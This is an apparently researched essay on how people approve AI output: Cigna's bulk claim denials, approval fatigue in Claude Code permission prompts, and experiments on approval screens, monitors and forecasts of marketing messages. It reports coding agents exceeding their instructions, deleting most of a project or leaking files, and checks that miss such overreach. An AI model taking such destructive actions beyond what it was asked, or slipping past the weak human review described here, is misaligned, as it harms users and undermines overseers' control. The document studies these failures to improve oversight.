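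In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), Johann Laux proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers can be incompetent or have bad incentives. His principles include requiring overseers to justify their decisions, limiting their terms and having several people decide together. A company could adopt these by rotating approvers and asking them to write down why a risky segment is acceptable. But seven people had to approve Tank Day, so adding approvers is not enough if each relies on the others.

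Green's objection is especially strong for Article 50(4), because there human review replaces the label telling readers that AI wrote the text. If the review is a rubber stamp, readers of a health page get neither a proper check nor a label. Requiring a label on reviewed text as well would remove this risk, but readers could then not use the label to tell an AI-assisted translation that an editor had carefully corrected from an unchecked page.

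## How approval becomes automatic: insurance denials and coding agents

Green's objection depends on the factual claim that people mostly fail at the checking that policies require of them. Journalists and companies have measured how people approve software's proposals in two settings. At an American health insurer, doctors signed refusals to pay for medical tests and treatment. In software development, programmers allow or forbid the commands that an AI system proposes to run on their computers. In both settings, as in marketing, software makes a proposal and a person has to agree before it takes effect. But a programmer may get a hundred small requests in a day, whereas a marketing approver may get one campaign with 120 emails.

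### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, keeps a list of the tests and procedures it accepts for particular illnesses. The company calls the list PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. If a patient's test doesn't match the diagnosis on the claim, Cigna's software marks the claim for refusal. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so the software's refusal then goes to one of Cigna's medical directors for approval.

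In 2023, the investigative news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that these doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal records, they refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described an even faster pace: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." One medical director refused 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have taken her about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each.

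If the doctors had spent five minutes on each claim, the 300,000 refusals would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of about 70 full-time doctors over the two months. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team developed the system, said that reviewing every refusal by hand would be inefficient and would require hiring many more doctors. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each had handled, on which a doctor who opened every file would have looked very slow.

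Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the figure is strong evidence of rubber stamping. It doesn't show how many of the refusals were wrong. Muney argued that the list only picked out claims Cigna had a right to refuse. If the list was medically sound, opening each file would seldom have changed the decision. PxDx also didn't always replace a careful review. Cigna had been paying many cheap claims without examining them, because a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014, staff considering whether to add a nerve test to the list expected it to produce 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal.

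The list could still be wrong about a particular patient. Nick van Terheyden's doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he probably could not have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal, so it could learn little from appeals about how often the list was wrong.

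Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from receiving care. It did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers, which former Cigna doctors said were total denials.

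Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse Cigna's doctors of denying thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". In March 2025 the judge let the case proceed but dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He also agreed with Cigna that three of the plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but what the doctors did with its output matters more for designing an approval step than what PxDx is called.

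The California court has not yet decided whether the doctors' reviews were lawful. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the court had set the trial for 30 November 2027, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). On 30 October the plaintiffs asked to sue on behalf of 3 million people, as Hoff reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026). Other patients are suing over PxDx in Connecticut.

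### Why a high approval rate proves little

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and can run commands on the programmer's computer, for instance to test a program or delete old files. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the programmer for permission before running many commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

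Anthropic takes the later figure as a sign that many users click without reading. That may well be true, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to establish it. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 950 are sound. A perfect reviewer approves only the sound ones, which is a rate of 95%. Someone who reads nothing and rejects every twentieth proposal also approves 95%, but will probably approve all but two or three of the 50 bad ones.

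If reviewers approve every sound proposal, their rejection rate is the share of proposals that are bad multiplied by the share of bad proposals they catch. Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests. They could be catching every error by an agent that is wrong 3% of the time, half the errors by one that is wrong 6% of the time, or a tenth of the errors by one that is wrong 30% of the time. In practice, reviewers also reject sound proposals because they want something else, which makes the rate even harder to interpret.

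The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work. They may read plans more carefully, since plans appear less often than commands and are easier to understand. But a plan also gives people more to disagree with, and a user may reject a good one because they would rather do the job another way. The figure at least suggests that people who approve nearly every command are willing to reject some of what they are shown.

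The 97% approval rate also leaves out the many actions that users let Claude Code take without asking. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either switched off all permission requests at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about certain kinds of commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

A marketing manager has the same difficulty with an approver who passes nearly every campaign. A rejection quota wouldn't help, because the approver could meet it by sending back a few campaigns for punctuation errors.

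### A dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic has tested how reviewers respond to a proposal known to be bad. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for what it described as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no damage.

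Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a second AI system decides whether to allow each action. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%).

Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of those, so adding a human reviewer to auto mode would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people too, since the testers caught about 5% of them compared with 15% of the rest. A marketing team that adds a person to an automated check may get just as little extra protection if the person only clicks through the results.

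The testers also did worse in longer sessions, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. This is approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as a person faces more requests to approve. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, some of the decline may have occurred because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 requests.

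Fatigue also accounts for only a small part of the failure, since about 83% of the testers approved the command even early in the session. Giving them fewer requests would have helped with the drop from 17% to 5% in the share who caught the danger, but most would still have missed it.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake would not have damaged their own files, so they may have been less careful than a programmer with a year's work on the computer. Anthropic also makes auto mode and published the experiment to explain why it was becoming the default. Even so, 13.6% is so poor that the bias would have to be very large for the true figure to be respectable.

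### What programmers say they do

Programmers describe themselves as more careful than this. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. The respondents were volunteers, so the figures can't be compared directly with those for Anthropic's testers. Programmers who read a command carefully may also fail to recognise that it is dangerous.

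A third of the respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests were so similar. Another said that if he had three hours left to deliver something, he would not read anything and would just test whether the result worked. In response to a separate question, 31.8% said they supervise an agent less closely once it has proved reliable.

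This last habit is reasonable up to a point. An agent that has run the same test correctly 50 times will probably run it correctly again, but those successes are very weak evidence of how it will behave the first time it tries to delete a folder. Likewise, an approver who has seen 50 good newsletters from an AI system has learned almost nothing about how it will handle a segment that might include self-excluded gamblers.

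About three-quarters of the respondents said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain more access to the computer, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it works only if people can tell from a request that it is dangerous.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. They judged that the user's review had contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to act without asking. In 31, the request for approval didn't include enough information for the user to make a decision. A few reports fell into both groups.

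One of their examples is a request to run "python3 setup.py", a common way to install a program. A user who approves it allows whatever code is in that file to run, but the request doesn't show that code. Similarly, an approver who sees only the segment name "lapsed customers" may not be able to tell that a consent rule is missing, however carefully they read the name. The way approval screens present such information is therefore worth testing in a separate experiment.

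In the 80 cases of automatic approval, people often switched off approval requests out of annoyance, because a single session could bring hundreds of them. In one report, a user of the coding program Cursor turned off its deletion protection so the agent could remove some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

These numbers don't measure how often automatic approval leads to harm, because people post about an agent that wiped their drive but seldom about one that worked properly or a bad command they refused. The researchers also counted other causes: the AI model contributed to 168 of the reports, and weaknesses in the surrounding software contributed to 218. A better reviewer might have prevented some of these failures, and so might software that kept the agent from deleting a whole drive.

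### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

If people get worse as the requests pile up, reviewing more could in theory catch less. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simple formula for a reviewer's reliability, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s · max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of actions the reviewer has been asked to check, and C is the number they can check before they begin to tire. Each review beyond C lowers their reliability by s, down to a minimum of r_min.

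Turan sets s at 0.02 and r_min at 0.2. With C at 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th review. At the 45th, 20 reviews past capacity, reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6. It falls to 0.2 at the 65th and stays there.

Turan then simulated this reviewer on 125 actions that a coding agent might take, 83 of which counted as dangerous. An AI model gave each action a risk score. Actions that scored above a chosen threshold went to the simulated reviewer, and the rest went ahead unchecked. Lowering the threshold sends more actions to the reviewer, so fewer dangerous ones escape review, but it also tires the reviewer sooner. The table shows what share of actions went to the reviewer when the least danger got through, and compares that result with reviewing every action.

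| Reviews before the reviewer tires (C) | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When C is 25, about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions get through if every action is reviewed, and about 35 get through if only 64% of actions are reviewed.

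Suppose a marketing campaign has 100 emails, 10 of which contain a serious error, and the approver tires as in Turan's formula with C at 25. If the approver reads all 100 in random order, their average reliability is about 56%, so they catch between five and six of the errors. If software first sorts the emails into a risky half with nine errors and a safe half with one, and the approver reads only the risky half, their average reliability is 87% and they catch nearly eight of the nine. The error in the safe half goes out, but the campaign has about two errors left instead of four or five.

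The benefit depends on how well the software sorts the emails by risk. If it does no better than chance, each half contains five errors, and an approver who reads one half catches about four of the ten, fewer than by reading everything. In this example, the risky half has to contain more than six of the ten errors for the approver to catch more by skipping the rest. An organisation that wants to exempt low-risk emails from approval should therefore check how many errors its software puts in the low-risk pile.

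The approver could also share the work. Two people reading 50 emails each would catch nearly nine of the ten errors, without having to trust the sorting. Turan's formula doesn't account for rest, but an approver who reads 25 emails a day for four days would presumably do better than one who reads all 100 in an afternoon. Both options take time or money, which companies hope to save by using AI.

Turan's simulation involved no real reviewers. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to people's behaviour, and says the result follows directly from that assumption. About two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, far more than most reviewers would see in practice. The simulation shows that reviewing everything can be worse than reviewing less, but not that it is worse for any particular team.

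Anthropic's experiment suggests that Turan's formula greatly overestimates how many dangerous actions a fresh reviewer catches. The formula assumes that a reviewer catches 100% at first and never less than 20%. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% when they were fresh, which is less than the formula predicts for an exhausted reviewer.

Turan acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, and says that the simulation's figures for missed danger are therefore lower bounds. In the marketing example, if the approver catches only 17% of errors when fresh and tires at the same relative rate, reading only the risky half catches 1.3 of the ten errors, compared with 0.9 for reading everything. With such a reviewer, changing how many emails are sent for review makes little difference, and the company has to find out why the approver misses errors.

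Someone also has to decide which actions in the simulation count as dangerous. Turan had language models label the same 125 actions in the roles of three reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 safe and the "cautious" one only 45. Although these reviewers were simulated, two marketing approvers who read with equal care could easily differ as much over a pushy discount email. Their approval rates would then reflect their tolerance for risk more than their attention.

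### The case for asking less often

One response is to stop asking people to approve each step. On this view, most permission requests waste attention, and people would do better to let the AI work and then review the finished result. Anthropic has largely adopted this view. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans have started in auto mode by default, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

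Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of changes submitted for addition to a project. It doesn't report how many of those changes later had to be undone, and the customers who adopted the feature early may have been more productive anyway.

Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the view that manual approval wasn't protecting people, but users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode,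 its rate would look lower even if it was no safer.

In an earlier test, auto mode let through 17% of 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software had identified the danger but wrongly treated a request to clean something up, or earlier approval of a similar action, as consent to the dangerous step.

The same danger arises if software learns from a person's past decisions when to stop asking for approval. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than what the person wants. An AI system trained on a tired approver's clicks would learn to approve the kind of material the approver had not read.

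Another way to reduce the number of requests is to have people write rules in advance. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Those who wrote their own rules blocked less of the agent's overreach than those who approved each action or left the decision to an AI model. Most of their rules required the agent to ask them first, and when it asked, they approved most of the overreaching actions. This is a bad sign for continuous marketing systems like Coworker, where the approver mainly sets limits, because a limit that requires the agent to ask only helps if the approver then makes a good decision.

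Reviewing the finished work seems more promising. Adobe's merchandising team maintains pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries. Its coding agents build and check those pages in auto mode, and its engineers then review the completed changes. Of Anthropic's examples, this is the closest to marketing. The division of labour is reasonable because the engineers can spend their time checking the prices customers will see instead of approving each command.

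Zhong and colleagues built a similar arrangement into a file system. Their program, YoloFS, holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen their combined effect and accepted them. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions.

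When review comes late, an early mistake can spoil all the work built on it. In another study that Salerno and colleagues cite, 48 participants preferred to confirm steps along the way instead of only at the end. A marketing approver who finds a wrong segment rule after the system has written 120 emails may have to throw them all away. Losing them matters much less if AI can rewrite them in minutes than if a copywriter spent two weeks on them.

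YoloFS still requires permission before an agent reads private files, because nobody can undo the leak of a password. A company can't take back a marketing email either, so it could keep the approval before sending and drop the approvals for drafts, which it can change or delete.

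## An experiment on what the approval screen shows

A company that keeps the approval before sending must still decide what to show on the approver's screen. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) compared four screens for approving an AI agent's actions. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media communities and assigned 20 to each screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, for a total of 960.

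The requests came from an agent doing office tasks, and half of the requests were unsafe. An unsafe request could look harmless because the problem lay in earlier steps. For example, an agent might ask to send a file to an approved recipient after adding data that the user had said not to share. An approver could miss the problem with the free bets and the list of people with gambling problems in the same way.

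### Four screens

One group saw only a short description of what the agent wanted to do, and another saw the exact action. A third saw a full log of the agent's steps in time order, and the last saw the same facts arranged around the combined consequence of approving the action.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
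| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Each group judged 120 unsafe requests. The volunteers with the short description approved 66 of them, and those with the consequence screen approved 29. Compared with the short description, the consequence screen led to 37 more refusals of unsafe requests and only 7 more refusals of legitimate ones, so it did not reduce unsafe approvals just by making people refuse everything.

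Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, even as a log. The group with the log approved 27 fewer unsafe requests than the group with the short description. But the added information also made decisions slower. At the median speeds, 120 decisions would take about 33 minutes with the short description, 77 with the log and 66 with the consequence screen.

### The same facts in a different order

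The key comparison is between the log and the consequence screen. They contain the same facts, so any difference in how well people do should come from how the facts are arranged. If people do better with the log than with the short description, the reason may simply be that they know more. The key comparison matters to a company because a log is easy to produce, whereas a person or a program has to work out the consequence and may get it wrong.

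The volunteers with the log approved 39 unsafe requests, and those with the consequence screen approved 29. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence screen (95% interval: 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher). If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped, there is about a 90% chance that the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals. That is encouraging, but most researchers would want stronger evidence before calling the question settled.

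The interval is wide because each group had only 20 people. Cautious people refuse more requests than trusting people do, so 120 decisions by 20 people provide less information than 120 decisions by 120 different people. Judging from the width of the interval, a new study would need roughly 90 people per screen to have a good chance of detecting a difference of this size.

The researchers also did not preregister the study by publishing their analysis plan before collecting the data. This makes it easier to choose, even unintentionally, the analysis that gives the most interesting result. They describe their analyses as exploratory. They say they assigned people to the screens but don't say whether they did so at random, so the group that saw the consequence screen may have been more careful to begin with.

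Hossain and colleagues found that reviewers understood more and decided faster with the consequence screen than with the log. But the consequence screen did not help when the violation depended on several intermediate steps. This is a significant weakness, because reviewers most need help with long chains of steps. The researchers suggest that a single statement may compress too much in such cases, and that a diagram or a step-by-step explanation might work better.

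An approver at a company would also see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and people approve safe and unsafe requests at the same rates as in the study. Compared with the log, the consequence screen would stop one or two more unsafe requests and wrongly hold up about 16 more legitimate ones. That may be worthwhile if the unsafe requests are emails to self-excluded gamblers and the legitimate ones only go out a day late. The rates would probably change in practice, because people who rarely see a problem tend to stop looking for one, and because 12 decisions are too few to show the fatigue that Anthropic's testers displayed after 50.

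### Four design principles

Hossain and colleagues built the consequence screen on four principles and tested all four together, so their study can't show how much each one contributes.

The screen should restate the user's original instruction so that a reviewer can compare the agent's request with it, instead of judging only whether the request seems reasonable. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) shows why this comparison is needed. Everyone in the experiment saw plain-language descriptions of what the agent wanted to do, including the data, recipient or amount involved, but those who decided on every action still approved 40.3% of the ones that went beyond the assigned task.

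Of the 34 people in that group, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. They seem to have judged whether each action was useful or harmful, and a call to the airport does sound helpful, although nobody had asked for it. It is unclear how many would have refused the call if the original task had appeared beside the request, since some may have known that the call was outside the task and wanted it anyway.

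The screen should also show the exact action, and the approval should apply only to that action. Otherwise the agent could change the recipient or the file after the reviewer approves it. The final-form rule for medicine advertising is based on the same principle.

An approver can see the exact action and still learn little from it, as with the command to run a setup file that Zhong and colleagues describe. The screen should therefore state the combined consequence of the action and the earlier ones. Hossain and colleagues built a system in which monitoring software tracks which data went into each file and compares the result with the user's restrictions.

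They tested this software separately on scripted cases. It detected 69 of 80 violations that could be recognised only by combining several steps. When they removed its record of where the data came from, it detected 48. When they removed the comparison with the user's instruction, it detected only 30, and its false alerts rose from 5 to 15 in 120 harmless cases. A general warning that an action is "sensitive" therefore seems to work much less well than checking the action against what the user has forbidden.

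Finally, every statement on the screen should link to evidence that the reviewer can inspect, and the screen should show when evidence is missing. Reviewers need this because the summary can be wrong. Across all 120 violations in the test, including the simpler ones, the software missed seven and returned "unknown" for six more. If the screen presents one of the seven missed violations as safe, a reviewer who trusts it may do worse than a reviewer with no summary.

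The same software can also block actions without asking anyone. In runs designed to make two AI agents break the user's restrictions, blocking reduced the number that ended in an unsafe action from 52 to 6 of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. This effect was much larger and clearer than that of any of the screens. Blocking also stopped each agent from completing four harmless tasks. But the software had complete records of what the agents did. When some records were missing and the software blocked every uncertain case, the agent completed only 76.7% of the harmless tasks. An approver would be more useful reviewing the uncertain cases, with a note of what is missing, than confirming cases the software can already decide.

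### A clearer display and false confidence

A display can make a reviewer feel better informed without helping them catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

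In the initial study, participants used the standard display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's price, so it estimated one, and only half of those participants noticed.

The researchers then tried three shorter displays. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of what a correct answer required and a list of the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so some of the gap may be due to task difficulty. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still read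 the wrong price.

For the last study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full list of steps and linked each item to the relevant screenshot. A green tick marked each requirement that the agent had met. Participants who correctly spotted an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the standard one, although with so few people the difference could be chance. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the standard one, a difference of two answers out of 48.

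The reported averages imply that participants gained those two answers by rejecting fewer correct ones, since they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Their confidence when they missed an error rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers had prepared the ticks from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got a tick.

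This helps reconcile the study with the more hopeful result for the consequence screen. Both displays reorganise a long record around what the reviewer needs to know. But in one study the display repeated the agent's mistakes, while in the other the facts came from separate software that the designers assumed to be reliable. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the next test should include deliberately wrong summaries. Nobody yet knows whether reviewers would follow the links and catch the mistakes.

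A tick can mislead even when it is accurate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code that still passed the automatic checks. The instructions explained that these checks covered only basic functions, but participants missed the fault in 43 of 71 tasks. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

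Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the fault and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairs, so the figures don't prove that another five minutes of reading would have found the remaining faults. A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden fault. These numbers are too small to rely on, though they are consistent with the other results. An approver who sees "consent check passed" needs to know what the check covered, and may need to be reminded of it.

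Explanations can have a similar effect on confidence. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people classified news articles first alone and then with an AI system's help. Their confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75 out of 7, and it rose whether the AI was right or wrong and whatever kind of explanation they saw. The AI matched the reference answers for only 49% of the articles, so its help gave them little reason to be more confident.

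### Evidence beside the claim

Linking statements to evidence has better support, although people don't always use the links. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to accept an AI system's verdicts on factual claims or do more research. Participants could click to open the two documents behind each verdict. They rated this evidence as the most useful information on the screen, but used it less often when the screen also showed a written explanation. They returned to the evidence when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed, so they may not check it when an explanation is false but convincing.

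One remedy is to put the relevant passage beside the claim. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built for courts deciding debt cases in which the borrower has not responded. The case files average about 55 pages. For each legal requirement, the assistant indicates whether the file meets it and shows the quotation or table it relied on, with the page. The software copies each quotation from the original file and discards any it can't find there, so the assistant can't show an invented one.

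The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant. Students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often and took about a quarter less time. They also caught 17 of the 18 cases where the creditor was asking for more than its original complaint allowed, compared with 11 for the students working alone.

However, no group received the recommendations without the quotations, so the experiment doesn't show how much the quotations helped. The assistant alone was right in 87% of cases about whether the creditor had proved the date of the last payment and sued in time, compared with 78% for students alone and 88% for students with the assistant. A student who simply followed the assistant would therefore have done almost as well as the students who used it. Worledge and colleagues found that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes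 but sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that students without it had judged correctly.

Research on advertising is scarcer. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five reviewers examined 120 AI-generated product videos with an AI system's findings on the screen. The system had flagged 91% of the scenes in which any reviewer marked the product as wrong, but it had flagged 70% of all the scenes, so flagging the same number at random would have covered about 70% of the marked ones. Reviewers could also turn a finding into their own mark by clicking a thumbs-up. If a company records such clicks as human findings, its reviewers will appear to agree with the software, and the company will not know how many of the problems they would have found, or disputed, without it.

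## How well a message's effect can be forecast

An approver can't check a forecast that an email will bring in 500 extra orders the way they can check a product claim against its source, because nobody has placed the orders yet. The best guide to its accuracy is how similar forecasts have turned out, and the clearest evidence comes from a few very large experiments whose results researchers asked people to predict.

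### Twenty-two texts about flu shots

*A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies* (Milkman, Gandhi and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of 22 text-message reminders on 689,693 patients of Walmart's American pharmacies. A megastudy is an experiment that compares many ideas at once, using the same population and measure of success. The researchers randomly assigned each patient to one of the reminders or to a control group that received no texts, called a holdout in marketing. About 30,000 people received each reminder.

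The Communication Initiative's *A 680,000-person Megastudy of Nudges to Encourage Vaccination in Pharmacies* reports that 29.4% of patients in the control group got a flu shot at Walmart between late September and the end of December 2020. The reminders raised that share by 2.0 percentage points on average. As with the shop's win-back email, most people who acted after getting a message would have done so anyway. Crediting the texts with every vaccination that followed would overstate their effect almost sixteenfold.

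The best of the 22 reminders, two texts sent three days apart, raised vaccinations by 2.9 points. The second text said that a flu shot was "waiting for you". The top result among so many usually reflects some luck as well as merit, so the measured effect tends to be too high. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) calls this the winner's curse and recommends adjusting the top result downward. For the flu texts, the adjustment lowers the estimate from 2.9 points to 2.7.

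Timing seems to have mattered at least as much as wording. *Behavioral Insight Based Interventions to Increase Vaccine Uptake* (Ellis, 2023) ranks all 22 reminders by effect. Eleven of the top 12 included a second text three days later, and none of the bottom ten did. A plain reminder sent twice came third. An approver who compared only the wording could easily have missed this.

Neither experts nor laypeople expected the "waiting for you" texts to work best. Laypeople's forecasts were otherwise fairly accurate. *Megastudy scepticism* (Collins, 2022) reports that they had a correlation of 0.6 with the actual vaccination rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, and that they were about right on the average gain. The forecasts of the scientists who designed the texts didn't correlate with the results at all.

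It is less clear whether the scientists expected too much or too little. Collins says they underestimated the gain by around 25%. But Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, found that 24 scientists predicted an average gain of 4.5 points, more than double the actual gain. Both could be right if Collins's figure describes a typical scientist and Bowen's is a mean, since a few very high guesses can raise a mean substantially. Such guesses would also explain why Bowen's 95% interval for the scientists' average error is so wide, from 0.3 to 5.9 points. An approver who reads that "experts expect 4.5 points" should ask how many experts there were and how much they disagreed.

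Bowen also found that predicting no effect for every text would have been more accurate than the scientists' forecasts. This is partly because the scoring squares each error, which gives large errors extra weight. The average of the scientists' forecasts missed the average gain by 2.4 points, while a forecast of zero missed it by 2.1, so averaging several people's forecasts would have removed most of the disadvantage. A forecast of zero for every text also doesn't help in choosing among the 22 reminders, all of which worked.

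### Gym visits and free rides

Forecasters did much worse on an earlier experiment by Milkman and others, which tested 53 four-week programmes of messages and small rewards on 61,293 members of the gym chain 24 Hour Fitness. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioral science* reports that 45% of the programmes produced a statistically significant increase in weekly visits, ranging from 9% to 27%. The best one offered tiny rewards for coming back after a missed workout. Only 8% of the programmes had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended.

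Bowen compares these results with the forecasts of 90 people who worked for behavioural science companies. They expected the average programme to add 2.5 visits a week, but it added about one visit every six weeks. Members in the control group went 1.48 times a week, so the forecasters in effect predicted that text messages and Amazon points would get people to the gym about four times a week. The forecast looks much less plausible when compared with the baseline, which is attendance without the campaign.

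The forecasters also failed to identify the best programmes, but Collins argues that this proves little. Each person rated only three of the 53, and each programme received about five forecasts from practitioners. The experiment's own ranking was also uncertain. Although it had 61,000 participants, most programmes had fewer than 1,000, and even the top programme was statistically distinguishable from fewer than half of the others. A forecaster who disagreed with the ranking may therefore have been right. Collins's objection doesn't explain why the forecasts of effect size were too high by a factor of ten or more.

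A third experiment gave forecasters a better chance of being right. *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* (Milkman, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) tested eight sets of texts about COVID-19 boosters on 3.66 million patients of the pharmacy chain CVS in November 2022. One set offered a free return trip to the pharmacy with Lyft, a ride-hailing service. Later, 199 laypeople and 163 behavioural scientists with PhDs read the exact messages, learned how many people in the control group had got a booster, and predicted the booster rate for each message.

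Laypeople and experts both expected the free rides to do best, so a manager who trusted either forecast would have paid for them. The median layperson predicted that 25.4% of the patients offered a ride would get a booster within 30 days, and the median expert predicted 11.9%. The actual figure was about 6%, no better than for a plain reminder.

The table compares the forecast effect sizes with the results in these experiments. It also includes 126 trials, which Bowen also analysed, by two American "nudge units", teams that test small changes to letters, forms and messages. The CVS row leaves out the free rides and gives median forecasts, while the other rows give means.

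| Experiment | Result without the message | Average gain | Forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym programmes | 1.48 visits a week | 0.17 visits | 2.5 visits (practitioners) |
| Walmart flu texts | 29.4% vaccinated | 2.0 points | 4.5 points (scientists) |
| CVS booster texts | 5.1% vaccinated | 1.1 points | 3.4 points (experts), 12.2 points (laypeople) |
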